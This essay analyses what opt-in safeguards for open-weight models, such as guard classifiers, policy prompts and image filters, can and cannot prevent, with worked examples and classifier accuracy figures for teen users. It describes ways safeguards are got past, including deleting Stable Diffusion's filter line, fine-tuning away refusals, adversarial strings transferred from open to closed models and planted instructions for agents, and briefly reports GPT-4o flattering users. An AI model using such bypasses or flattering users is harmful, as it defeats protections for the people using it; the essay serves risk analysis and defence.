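# What opt-in safeguards for open-weight AI models can and cannot protect against

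## What opt-in safeguards are and where they sit

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss language models and Black Forest Labs' FLUX image generators. The developer, which trains the model and publishes its weights, often also publishes separate safety tools, such as a second model that screens messages or a filter that blocks sexual pictures. These tools are opt-in safeguards. They sit outside the model and work only if whoever runs the model chooses to run them too.

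Built-in safeguards are part of the model's weights, so every copy includes them. A developer creates them during training, by removing dangerous material from the data or by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) lists built-in and opt-in safeguards together as layers of one defence: filtered training data and corrective training inside the model, then filters that the company supplies to whoever deploys it. These layers differ in who has to act for them to work, which determines whom each layer can protect, and from what.

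### Weights, and what a download changes

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines weights as the numerical values that specify how a model turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these values repeatedly until the model performs well, and the final values are stored in a file. The file for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, contains about 117 billion weights and takes up roughly 65 gigabytes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), this model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

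A model's weights are numbers in a file, and running the model takes a separate program, the inference code, which loads the weights, passes in a message and collects the reply. Developers usually publish some inference code with the weights and can put a filter in it. But as Seger and colleagues point out, other people can easily write their own inference code, or have a chatbot write it, and the model will run even if their code doesn't match the developer's.

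A holder is anyone who has a copy of the weights and can run them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that holders can alter the model as they like, including by fine-tuning it (training it further on data they choose), and that the developer cannot watch what they do with it. A company that serves a model from its own computers can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this for a copy on somebody else's machine.

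The developer also cannot take a release back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served only from its own computers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It had no comparable way to withdraw copies of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, when Casper and colleagues wrote.

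### One message through a homework app

Suppose a small company builds a homework-help app on an open-weight language model. The company is a deployer, a holder who offers the model to other people in an app or service. A fifteen-year-old student asks the app how few calories someone that age can live on. The student is a user, who controls neither the model nor its safeguards. The question may be biology homework, or it may be a sign of disordered eating. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* places disordered eating under self-harm in the default policy for Llama Guard 4, a screening model that Meta publishes for use with its Llama language models.

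If the company has installed the usual safeguards, the question takes this route:

1. **Input check (separate code).** The app passes the question to a guard classifier, a model that labels a message as allowed or not allowed under a written policy. Llama Guard 4 returns the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" and a second line with the categories that the message violates. The company's own code settles what happens next: it can block the question, show a helpline number or let the question through.
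2. **Policy prompt (separate text).** The app places the company's standing instructions ahead of the question, for instance that the model is a tutor for schoolchildren and must not give diet plans. The company writes the words. The model's tendency to obey them comes from training, so this step leans on the weights.
3. **The model (weights).** The model writes an answer. Refusal training has its effect here, and so does anything the developer removed from the training data.
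4. **Output check (separate code).** The app calls the guard classifier again, this time with both the question and the draft answer, because the question gives context for judging the answer.
5. **Reply (separate code).** The app shows the student the answer, or a substitute if the output check failed.

If the company deletes the two checks and the policy prompt, the app still works. The student gets a reply, probably a little sooner, and sees no sign that anything is missing.

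NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also hosts models, explains on its Llama Guard 4 page that an input check catches a bad request before the model responds. An output check lets the model respond first. That is probably better for the calorie question, since a sensible tutor can explain what a growing body needs without giving a starvation target, while a crude input check would turn away the biology student as well.

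Guard classifiers are the best-known opt-in safeguard, but developers publish several kinds:

- Guard classifiers label what goes in and what comes out. Some, like Llama Guard 4, come with a default list of categories that a deployer can replace.
- Policy prompts are written instructions that a deployer attaches to every conversation.
- Filters against hostile instructions look for messages written to make a model ignore its rules. Meta offers one called Llama Prompt Guard 2, with a very small version for deployers who are short of computing power.
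- Watermarking code marks generated pictures so that other people can later recognise them as machine-made. The inference code for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 klein models contains a working example.

All of these safeguards need some care from the person installing them. For example, Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English and leaves deployers to test whether their apps are safe in other languages. A homework company with Spanish-speaking pupils could run every recommended tool and still have a weak check on Spanish inputs.

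### When the developer keeps the weights

The same company could instead build its app on a model that it reaches only through the developer's service. The app then sends the student's question to the developer's computers, which run the checks before and after the model runs and send back only the finished reply. The weights stay with the developer, and neither the company nor the student can remove the checks, because the developer runs them.

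*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes OpenAI's own layered safeguards. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first flag potentially relevant messages, and a slower reasoning model then reviews them against a detailed policy. In some launches, this review used as much as 16% of the total computing power. A deployer of an open-weight model that wanted equal protection would have to assemble these layers and pay for the computing power itself. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, developers now commonly layer safeguards, but skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

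Black Forest Labs offers the "pro" version of its image-editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, only through its own service and has released the "dev" version as open weights. On the service, according to NVIDIA's documentation for the model, customers cannot adjust or remove the filters for child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images, though they can adjust others, such as the filter for gore. The open version comes with filters in the same download area as the weights, but whoever runs the model has to connect them.

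Hosts fall between these two cases. A host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers for paying customers, such as app makers who do not want to buy graphics cards. Because the host operates the machines, it can impose checks that its customers cannot remove. It can also leave safeguards to its customers. NVIDIA, for example, advises users of the FLUX.2 klein model in its catalogue to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to put the host's instructions above the app maker's, and the app maker's above the user's, so that each business can set limits for those below it.

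### Opt-in, on by default, compulsory

Safeguards outside the weights reach people under three different arrangements, and it is easy to run them together because the software may be identical.

Under a plain opt-in arrangement, a safeguard does nothing until someone adds it. The smaller FLUX.2 klein models, with 4 billion parameters, work this way. According to *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, Black Forest Labs supplies filters for sexual and protected content and encourages deployers to use them, but the licence does not require them to.

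An on-by-default safeguard runs unless someone removes it. Meta's demonstration apps, for example, come with Llama Guard and related tools already connected, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Programmers who start from these apps get that protection without having to think about it, but those who start from the weights alone do not, and may not realize it is missing.

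On a developer's own service, a compulsory safeguard is one that customers cannot change, such as the Kontext filters, but for downloaded weights it is a legal duty. Black Forest Labs' licence for the larger klein models, which have 9 billion parameters, requires either filters or manual review of the results. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* give businesses that run certain FLUX models themselves much the same choice. The company has also reserved the right to contact known deployers of Kontext at random and verify that they comply. This gives registered businesses a real reason to keep the filters on, but the downloaded model can still produce images without them, and the company can only check deployers it knows about.

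On a holder's own machine, a default filter and a licence-required filter are both technically opt-in safeguards, because each works only while the holder runs it. The default helps a deployer who would forget to turn a filter on, and the licence gives a deployer who worries about being sued a reason to keep it. Whether either restrains a person who wants the harmful result is a separate question.

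### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, is the best-known early example of a model with a default filter. Stability AI released it to the public on 22 August 2022. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download it and run it at home, whereas OpenAI's rival DALL-E was available only as a service. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) identified this as the crucial difference between the two.

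Stability AI announced in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that the software package included a "Safety Classifier" by default. The classifier checked each picture after the model had generated it. According to *Add safety module functionality to readme*, an addition to the model's documentation proposed by the contributor natolambert, it compared the picture with a fixed list of unsuitable concepts using CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words as lists of numbers so that a program can measure how closely a picture matches an idea. Each concept had its own hand-set value for this comparison. The makers kept the list secret to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

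Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of inference code removed the filter, so people running the software at home didn't need to reverse-engineer it. This worked because the filter was a separate process that ran after the model, and the model itself was the same with or without it. Deleting the line required only a text editor, whereas fine-tuning a model to do something new takes data, computing power and some expertise.

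Stability AI told users that they could readily adjust the classifier's settings, and it described the purpose as removing "outputs that may not be desired by the model user". Read literally, that describes a filter for people who would rather not see certain pictures, and it was a reasonable design for them. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the company's website restricted sexual and violent prompts and that the downloadable model would not. The rules for the same request to the same model therefore depended on whose computer it ran on.

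### OpenAI's warning about gpt-oss

Three years later OpenAI was more explicit about the division of labour. When it released the gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, it warned in the model card that "developers and enterprises" would in some contexts need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around the models in OpenAI's service and products. (By "developers" OpenAI meant people who build apps, or deployers.) OpenAI normally publishes a "system card", which covers a model and everything the company builds around it. It called the gpt-oss document a "model card" because other people would build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

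OpenAI built substantial safeguards into gpt-oss by filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data and training the models to refuse a wide range of requests. In the card's tests on a deliberately hard set of realistic conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output in 95% of those where a person expressed an intent to self-harm and 69% of those seeking advice on non-violent wrongdoing. o4-mini, which OpenAI kept on its own servers, scored 86% and 66%, so the open model was no worse on these measures. In practice, the warning meant that an app built on gpt-oss lacked the additional safeguards OpenAI ran around o4-mini.

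One opt-in tool, the policy prompt, also worked less well on the open models. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could trick a model into printing a phrase that its standing instructions forbade. The closed o4-mini resisted 92% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 78% and gpt-oss-20b 64%. OpenAI concluded that a policy prompt may protect an app built on gpt-oss less than it protects one built on o4-mini, and added that deployers could fine-tune the models to resist the tricks they encounter. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI deliberately did not train that text to follow its content rules, so it told deployers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users. The homework app's output check therefore has to cover the reasoning too, or the app has to keep the reasoning off the student's screen.

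On 29 October 2025, twelve weeks after the release, OpenAI supplied one of the missing parts with gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open-weight guard classifiers based on a tool it uses internally. A deployer gives the classifier a policy and a message, and it returns a decision with its reasoning. Because the policy is not trained into the weights, the homework company could write its own rule on questions about dieting and revise it the next day. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate, and that its own is slow and costly to run on everything a busy service handles. It left app developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the classifier's decisions.

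## Why a safeguard restrains only people who cannot switch it off

OpenAI left app makers to decide whether to use gpt-oss-safeguard, and it could not make that decision for them after publishing its models' weights. The homework company and a fraudster who writes fake bank letters on a home computer can download the same model and classifier, but only the company has good reason to install the classifier. This difference explains most of what opt-in safeguards can and cannot do.

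### The argument in four premises

1. An opt-in safeguard acts only when whoever runs the model also runs the safeguard.
2. A holder who wants a harmful result has no reason to run a safeguard that would block it, and nobody can make them. The safeguard therefore does not reduce the harm that this holder does.
3. A deployer who wants to protect its users has a reason to run the safeguard, and those users cannot remove it.
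4. The safeguard catches a useful share of harmful messages. It therefore reduces harm in that deployer's app.

The two conclusions concern different people, so both can be true of the same piece of software. A little arithmetic shows how. Let H be the harm that one copy of a model would do with no safeguard, and let c be the share of that harm the safeguard catches when it runs. Let r be 1 if the safeguard runs and 0 if it does not. The harm that remains is:

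H × (1 − r × c)

Suppose the homework app would give 1,000 harmful answers a year without any checks, and its classifier catches 80% of them. The app always runs the classifier, so r is 1, c is 0.8, and 200 harmful answers remain. A classifier that caught 95% would leave 50. Now suppose the fraudster sends 1,000 letters a year without running the classifier. Then r is 0 and all 1,000 go out, whether the classifier would have caught 80% of them or 99%. Developers can raise c by building better tools, but the holder sets r by deciding whether to run them.

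Premise 1 is close to a definition. Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what people want and what they can access, and premise 4 is the one that needs to be measured.

### What can be said against each premise

A developer could avoid premise 1 by locking the safeguard and the model together so that neither runs alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes early proposals for doing this. The developer would encrypt the weights and keep the keys inside the graphics card, and the model would run, or accept changes, only after an authorised decryption step. Nobody has yet shown this working on a model near the frontier. It also has the same weakness as copy protection for films, because the customer's machine has to unlock the film to play it, so the machine's owner always has something to attack. If such a lock did hold, the safeguard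 would no longer be opt-in, because the holder would have no choice about using it. Premise 1 would still be true, but it would apply to fewer safeguards.

Other people can also run a published classifier on what a model produces. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) lists social media platforms among those who can limit the spread of nonconsensual intimate images. A platform could run an open guard classifier or image filter on its own machines to screen its own traffic. This is worth doing, but the filter would have no effect on the computer where somebody makes the images.

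Premise 2 needs a small correction. The fraudster has no reason to run a filter against fraud, but might well want one against obscenity, since swearing would make a fake bank letter less convincing.

Legal liability is unlikely to make a fraudster switch on a safety filter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access to weights, notes that under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, deployers of modified models bear product liability, and people who cause foreseeable harm through large-scale misuse face criminal and civil claims. The paper concedes, however, that liability gives commercial businesses an incentive but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. The law can punish a fraudster who is caught, but someone who has decided to commit fraud has already accepted a larger legal risk than the one for ignoring a safety tool. Seger and colleagues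 make the same point about licences, whose terms will do little to deter a person who intends serious harm.

A better objection is that many ill-intentioned people are not very good with computers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. But a lack of skill stops people from removing a safeguard only if it is already on. A plain opt-in safeguard takes some skill to install, so an unskilled fraudster can avoid it by doing nothing. A filter that is on by default does hinder such people, though perhaps not for long. Doctorow (2004) made a similar point in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, responding to people who defended copy protection as a "speedbump" for average customers. He answered that an average customer only has to search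 for a copy that someone more skilled has already unlocked.

One objection to premise 3 is that some deployers have a reason to install a safeguard but never do. Where one is installed, users who cannot remove it can still try to get around it by rewording a forbidden request until the classifier misses it. This is harder than switching the classifier off, because each new request may fail, and each failure can leave a record on the deployer's computers that gives the deployer grounds to close the account.

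Open weights make safeguards easier to evade, even in apps built on closed models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, to compute strings of characters that made the models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. An attacker can presumably download an open guard classifier and practise evading it in the same way before attacking an app that uses it.

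Users can also avoid a safeguard by leaving the app that has it. A teenager who finds the homework app too strict may try a laxer one or run a small model on a laptop. In the second case, the teenager becomes a holder of the model's weights, and the homework company's safeguards no longer apply.

Premise 4 depends on how well classifiers recognise harm, which varies with the kind of harm, the language and the user's age. A developer's accuracy figures may not carry over to a particular app, and a strict classifier will also block harmless questions. Still, the argument does not require a perfect classifier. A student who asks how few calories a person can live on will usually accept the first answer, so a classifier that catches eight in ten such questions prevents roughly eight in ten bad answers. Someone trying to get around the classifier will keep rephrasing the question until it misses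 one. So c is higher for accidents than for determined users, even when the same filter runs for both.

### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

Computer security faced a similar problem long before open-weight language models. *CWE-602*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that relies on a protection running on the customer's machine, where an attacker can modify it. A web shop makes this mistake if it lets the customer's browser calculate the price and then charges whatever the browser reports. The usual remedy is to repeat the check on the server. That remedy is not available for open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's server.

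In 2023 Seger and colleagues applied the reasoning to open models, focusing mainly on attackers. Besides citing the deleted line in Stable Diffusion's code, they wrote that users who exploit a released model's weaknesses have an incentive not to adopt an improved version. They were discussing patches, but the point applies equally to a filter that the developer offers on the day of release.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024), the technical report on a family of small open-weight language models, distinguished two risks. The first was that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent", regardless of the terms of use. The second was that the models might unintentionally harm app makers and their users, for instance by producing toxic language, inventing facts or leaking personal information. Google DeepMind mentioned filters only under the second risk. A company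 that serves a model from its own computers can use filters to reduce such accidents, but Gemma came without them. To help make up for this, Google DeepMind filtered the training data, tested the models and published a toolkit to help app makers keep their users safe. For the first risk, it promised further research and did not suggest that the toolkit would stop bad actors.

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in August 2025, says that people can trivially disable external safeguards. It adds that these safeguards can still protect against accidental harm and against harmful use by unsophisticated people, and that they give app makers something to build into products. The paper identifies two techniques as among the most important for open-weight models, curating the training data and auditing the model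 with full access to its weights, and neither depends on the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that external tools are "very valuable to release alongside open-weight models" but trivial to disable. Their paper lists 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. Filters for harmful output are not on the list because, according to a footnote, it covers only safeguards that apply to open releases and that a model's holder cannot trivially disable. They added that strategies outside this research agenda might still be crucial.

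Later in 2026, Tse and colleagues published a framework written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models. They write that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass add-on safeguards, but that these "still help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors", and give app makers a starting point. Z.AI, which publishes large open-weight models, has thus acknowledged the limits of the safeguards that such companies offer.

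The apparent growing agreement comes from documents that are not independent of one another. Elizabeth Seger, first author of the 2023 document, also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Casper and four people from the UK AI Security Institute. Tse and colleagues thank Casper for feedback and cite the Institute's post as the source of their sentence. The repetition adds little to the case for premises 1 and 2, which rest on logic and incentives. The lack of independence matters more for the claim about unsophisticated people, because that claim is about how people actually behave. The Institute stated it without measurements, and Tse and colleagues repeated it on the Institute's authority.

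The wording also changed in ways that affect the meaning. The Institute wrote of accidental harm, which covers a chatbot giving a starvation diet to a child who asked an innocent question, whereas "accidental misuse" suggests that the child did something wrong. The Institute also wrote of protecting against unsophisticated people, while Tse and colleagues wrote of deterring them. A filter can stop people who try and fail, but it deters only those who decide not to try. Deterrence is therefore a stronger claim, and probably a less plausible one for a filter on the person's own computer.

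### Three questions and six cases

The premises depend on who controls the safeguard, what that person wants, and whom the safeguard would protect. For any particular case, then, it helps to ask:

1. Who decides whether the safeguard runs?
2. Who wants the harm?
3. Who suffers it?

If the person who decides whether to turn on a safeguard also wants to cause harm, they will leave it off, however good it is. If someone else decides, the safeguard can run, and the next question is whether anyone will try to get past it.

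A company has a stronger reason to pay for good filters when the people at risk are its own customers, who may complain, leave or sue. If its app helps a customer cheat strangers, the company may never hear about it. Occasionally the person who decides whether to use a filter is also the person at risk, as with people who left Stable Diffusion's filter on because they preferred not to see certain pictures.

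An AI agent is a model that takes actions for its user, such as reading email or paying bills. An outsider can try to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or message that it will read. A deployer might also exploit its own users, for example by running a companion app to coax bank details out of lonely people.

| Case | Who decides whether it runs | Who wants the harm | Who suffers | Verdict |
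|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager in a careful app | The deployer | Nobody | The teenager | The safeguard protects the teenager whenever it recognises the danger. |
| A fraudster with the weights | The fraudster | The fraudster | Strangers | The safeguard does nothing, because the fraudster leaves it off. |
| A malicious user of a careful app | The deployer | The user | Usually strangers | The safeguard restrains the user until the user gets past it or moves to another model. |
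| An outsider planting instructions for an AI agent | The deployer | The outsider | The agent's user | The safeguard can block the instructions, though a patient outsider may find some that get through. |
| A careless deployer | The deployer | Nobody | The deployer's users | The safeguard would help, but it does nothing until the deployer installs it. |
| A deployer that exploits its own users | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer's users | The safeguard does nothing, and the users have no way to add it. |

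One way to sort these cases is by intention, on the view that filters help against accidents but not malice. The two risks in the Gemma report roughly follow this division. Srikumar and colleagues, reporting on a workshop that the Partnership on AI held with GitHub, recommend it as a principle for policy. They distinguish reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, from intentional misuse, which includes removing a model's guardrails. They say reckless use calls for product-safety rules, while misuse may call for public-safety measures, such as security protocols against biological weapons or teaching people to spot disinformation.

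Sorting the six cases by whether anybody wants the harm wrongly predicts what a filter will do in three of them, though it is a sensible way to divide work between government departments. The deployer's filter restrains the malicious user and the outsider, who both want harm, while the careless deployer's users go unprotected even though nobody in that case wants harm. The clearest comparison is between two fraudsters with identical plans, where the one using somebody else's app faces a filter and the one who has downloaded the weights does not.

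Who controls the safeguard is a better guide to whether it helps. In four of the cases, the person in control does not want the harm, and the safeguard already helps or would help if installed. In the other two, the person in control wants the harm, and the safeguard does nothing. That person's intentions still matter, because they are the only difference between a careful deployer and an exploitative one. Everyone else's intentions affect only how difficult the harm is to prevent.

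Srikumar and colleagues also consider control. They observe that a service that runs models for its customers can monitor use much as an app maker can, although they sit at different points in the supply chain. They also list Meta's Llama Guard among the tools that help app makers filter content, which matches its classification under the three questions.

### Built-in safeguards can be removed too

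A sceptic can accept the argument so far and still doubt that it is specific to opt-in safeguards. Casper and colleagues concede that people can undo the safeguards in any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. If someone who has the weights can delete a filter in a minute and train away a refusal in an hour, opt-in and built-in safeguards seem to differ only in degree.

For the most part, refusal training restrains only people who cannot remove it. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current fine-tuned defences, including those designed to resist tampering. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at fewer than 100 examples. According to Tse and colleagues, an attacker does not need to collect these examples, because the model will write them if prompted in the right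 way. When Casper and colleagues wrote, thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards deliberately trained away were already in circulation. Anyone who downloads one of these does not need to do any training.

Some developers have drawn the same conclusion about their own models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains the company's decision to publish its Inkling models, states that refusal behaviour is not a durable safeguard once the weights are public. The company therefore trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and tested what those versions could do. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it likewise warned that determined attackers could use further training to get past the models' refusals. Like an opt-in filter, refusal training therefore offers little protection against a determined person who has the weights.

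Filtering the training data is harder to undo than refusal training. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, so a little more training can make the model output it. A model trained without the dangerous material lacks that knowledge, so an attacker has to supply it. In research by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, removing harmful material before training was over ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added later.

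Filtering also has limits. Casper and colleagues report that its effects seem to last when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxic language. They also cite a study in which one form of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues point out that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody looks up and gives it.

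Defeating a built-in safeguard can take the holder of a model's weights an afternoon or much more work, and research can increase the work required. Casper and colleagues describe the realistic aim of tamper resistance as making harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. That aim makes no sense for a plain opt-in safeguard, because a fraudster can defeat even a perfect one by not turning it on. This is a difference in kind, although today's refusal training is so weak that the difference can look like a small one of degree.

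Closed models are vulnerable too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* stresses that attackers do not need open weights to remove guardrails by fine-tuning, and Tse and colleagues agree that customers of hosted fine-tuning services can train away a model's refusals. But the company that offers the service still holds the weights. It can inspect a customer's training data, run its own filters around the altered model and cut the customer off. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service called Tinker, says this continuing control makes hosted fine-tuning less risky than releasing weights. The answer to the first of the three questions is therefore the provider, even if a customer has trained away the refusals.

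Where the person in control is well-meaning, the ranking can reverse. *PRISM* (2024), a proposal for making open-source models safer, recommends separate modules that check prompts and outputs independently of the language model, on the grounds that training a model to behave well is more brittle. This reasoning holds for the homework company, though not for the fraudster, who can ignore the filter. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. If the company trained its tutor on a few thousand marked essays, it might weaken the model's caution about diets without noticing. The guard classifier has its own weights, which this training would not change, so it would go on checking the tutor's answers as before.

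## Accidental harm in consumer apps, especially to minors

Opt-in safeguards are most helpful to careful deployers like the homework company. How much they help these deployers depends on premise 4, the claim that the checks catch a useful share of harmful messages. Researchers have tested this for young users several times since 2025, with results ranging from very poor to fairly good.

*Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites survey findings that about two-thirds of American teenagers use AI chatbots and roughly three in ten use them daily. ChatGPT is by far the most popular, and OpenAI runs its own checks on it. Opt-in safeguards matter for the tutors, games and companion apps that other companies build on open-weight models.

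### OpenAI's teen safety policies

A classifier such as gpt-oss-safeguard needs a written policy, and a good one is hard to write. "Don't encourage eating disorders" sounds clear until a teenage wrestler asks how to make a weight class. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to turn such goals into precise rules, and end up with gaps or with filters that block too much. On 24 March 2026 the company therefore released ready-made policies, with advice from Common Sense Media, a charity that rates media for children, and everyone.ai, an organisation that works on AI and child development. The policies cover six areas:

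- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Each policy is a text file containing labels and worked examples. OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* is the set of instructions that comes with the files. For the calorie question, the homework company would send gpt-oss-safeguard the full policy on body ideals together with the student's message. The classifier returns one of the policy's labels, which the company can use to block the message or queue it for human review. The company can run the classifier while the student waits, or later on stored conversations.

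OpenAI also supplies a set of test messages for each policy and advises deployers to run them before changing the wording. If the homework company adds a sentence that permits biology questions, it can use the messages to check whether the sentence also lets through requests for crash diets.

OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they are not a "guarantee of teen safety". They leave out some of what it uses in its own products, and it urges deployers to add other protections, such as user controls, monitoring and age-appropriate replies. The announcement gives no error rates. None of the six areas is named for self-harm, medical advice, personal data or emotional dependence, so a deployer who wants to cover those has to extend the policies or write new ones.

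"Harm to minors" covers two different problems, and the policy on graphic sexual content addresses only one of them. It can keep explicit material away from a pupil using the homework app, but it does not stop an adult from deliberately misusing an image model at home to make sexual pictures of a child.

### How much the classifiers miss

A guard classifier's recall is the share of harmful messages it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Neither figure means much without the other, since a classifier that flagged every message would have perfect recall but a false positive rate of 100%.

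*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the detection tests on youth risks. Fifteen Americans aged 13 to 21 gave the researchers 344 conversations with ChatGPT, Character.ai and similar services. The researchers split these into single exchanges and labelled each one against a long list of risks to young people. Some risks were rare or absent in the real chats, so the researchers had language models write more conversations illustrating those risks. The final test had 2,921 exchanges, of which 797 were real and the rest synthetic. The researchers had labelled 1,852 of the full set as risky.

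The researchers ran five existing classifiers on this test, plus YouthSafe, which they had trained on the rest of their data. They published recall and precision, which is the share of flags that are correct. The false positive rates below are calculated from those figures and the sample size. The figures for Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Aegis are from the runs in which the researchers supplied their own list of youth risks.

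| Classifier | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| Perspective API | 23.0% | 17.3% |
| WildGuard | 44.0% | 9.6% |
| Aegis | 66.3% | 22.6% |
| YouthSafe | 88.7% | 21.0% |

Supplying the youth list barely changed the recall of Llama Guard 3, which had been 8.1% with its own categories, but raised that of Aegis from 45% to 66%. A written policy evidently helps only if the classifier can use it. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to apply written policies, but released it a month after this test appeared, so it isn't in the table.

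Some of the misses are debatable. The list of risks includes an AI giving relationship advice, and YouthSafe missed an exchange in which a teenager hoped to marry a girl and an AI character replied that it wouldn't be surprised if they did marry. Many parents wouldn't object to that. Llama Guard 3 was trained to find things like violent crime and hate speech, and much of its 92% miss rate comes from being tested on risks it wasn't trained to find. But it does have a category for self-harm, so this doesn't explain its misses there. On exchanges involving self-harm, grooming or mental health, Llama Guard 3 and the two commercial services each missed more than 84%, while Aegis missed 25% and YouthSafe 12%. YouthSafe was trained on material from the same sources as the test, so it would probably do somewhat worse in a new app.

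*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) reports a smaller test that is closer to the homework company's business. For the test, a language model wrote 65 unsafe prompts, based on 13 reported incidents in education, and 65 safe ones. Three versions of Llama Guard caught between 48% and 51% of the unsafe prompts. More than half of the 65 unsafe prompts were about cheating, such as a request for help to cheat in a maths test, and Llama Guard 3 has no category for cheating. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier detects danger, but it shows that a school app can install a respected safeguard with its default settings and still have no rule against cheating, which is what its teachers complain about most.

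The same classifier does better on harmful content in general. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of content moderators, found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Specialised guards raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but could miss more of the harms they had not been trained on. Upgrading to the newer Llama Guard 4 may not fix this. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, found that its categories are identical to those of Llama Guard 3.

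### One million messages a day

Suppose an app handles one million messages a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are harmful. Its classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which is better than anything in the table above. A day's results look like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

The filter catches 900 harmful messages and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. The classifier is accurate on each kind of message, but there are 999 harmless messages for every harmful one, and a small error on a very large group outweighs a large success on a small one. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then:

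precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

Under this formula, precision depends on how common harmful messages are, so a published figure can mislead a deployer. Yu and colleagues report 88% precision for YouthSafe, but 63% of the exchanges in their test were risky. In a million messages of which 0.1% were harmful, YouthSafe with the same error rates would catch about 890 of the 1,000 harmful messages and wrongly flag about 210,000 others, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a homework app, because algebra questions are easier to recognize as safe than the role-play with a film murderer that YouthSafe mistook for a real threat. Precision would also be higher in an app for distressed teenagers where 1% of messages are harmful. There, the classifier with 90% recall and 1% false positives would be right on about 48% of its flags.

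What the deployer should do with a flag depends on what a wrong one costs.

Blocking a message is immediate and takes little effort. A pupil who sends 20 harmless messages a day would be wrongly blocked about once every five days, which is tolerable if the app explains why and lets the pupil rephrase. But false alarms tend to cluster, so a class studying a massacre may trigger the filter all afternoon while a class doing fractions never does. A deployer who phoned parents about every flagged message would make 9,990 mistaken calls a day.

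With softer replies, the app still answers every message but answers flagged ones more carefully. A pupil whose message is wrongly flagged then gets a slightly overcautious answer, so the deployer can use a more sensitive classifier. *CR4T* (2026), which proposes rewriting unsafe replies to teenagers, argues that refusals can discourage them from seeking help at all.

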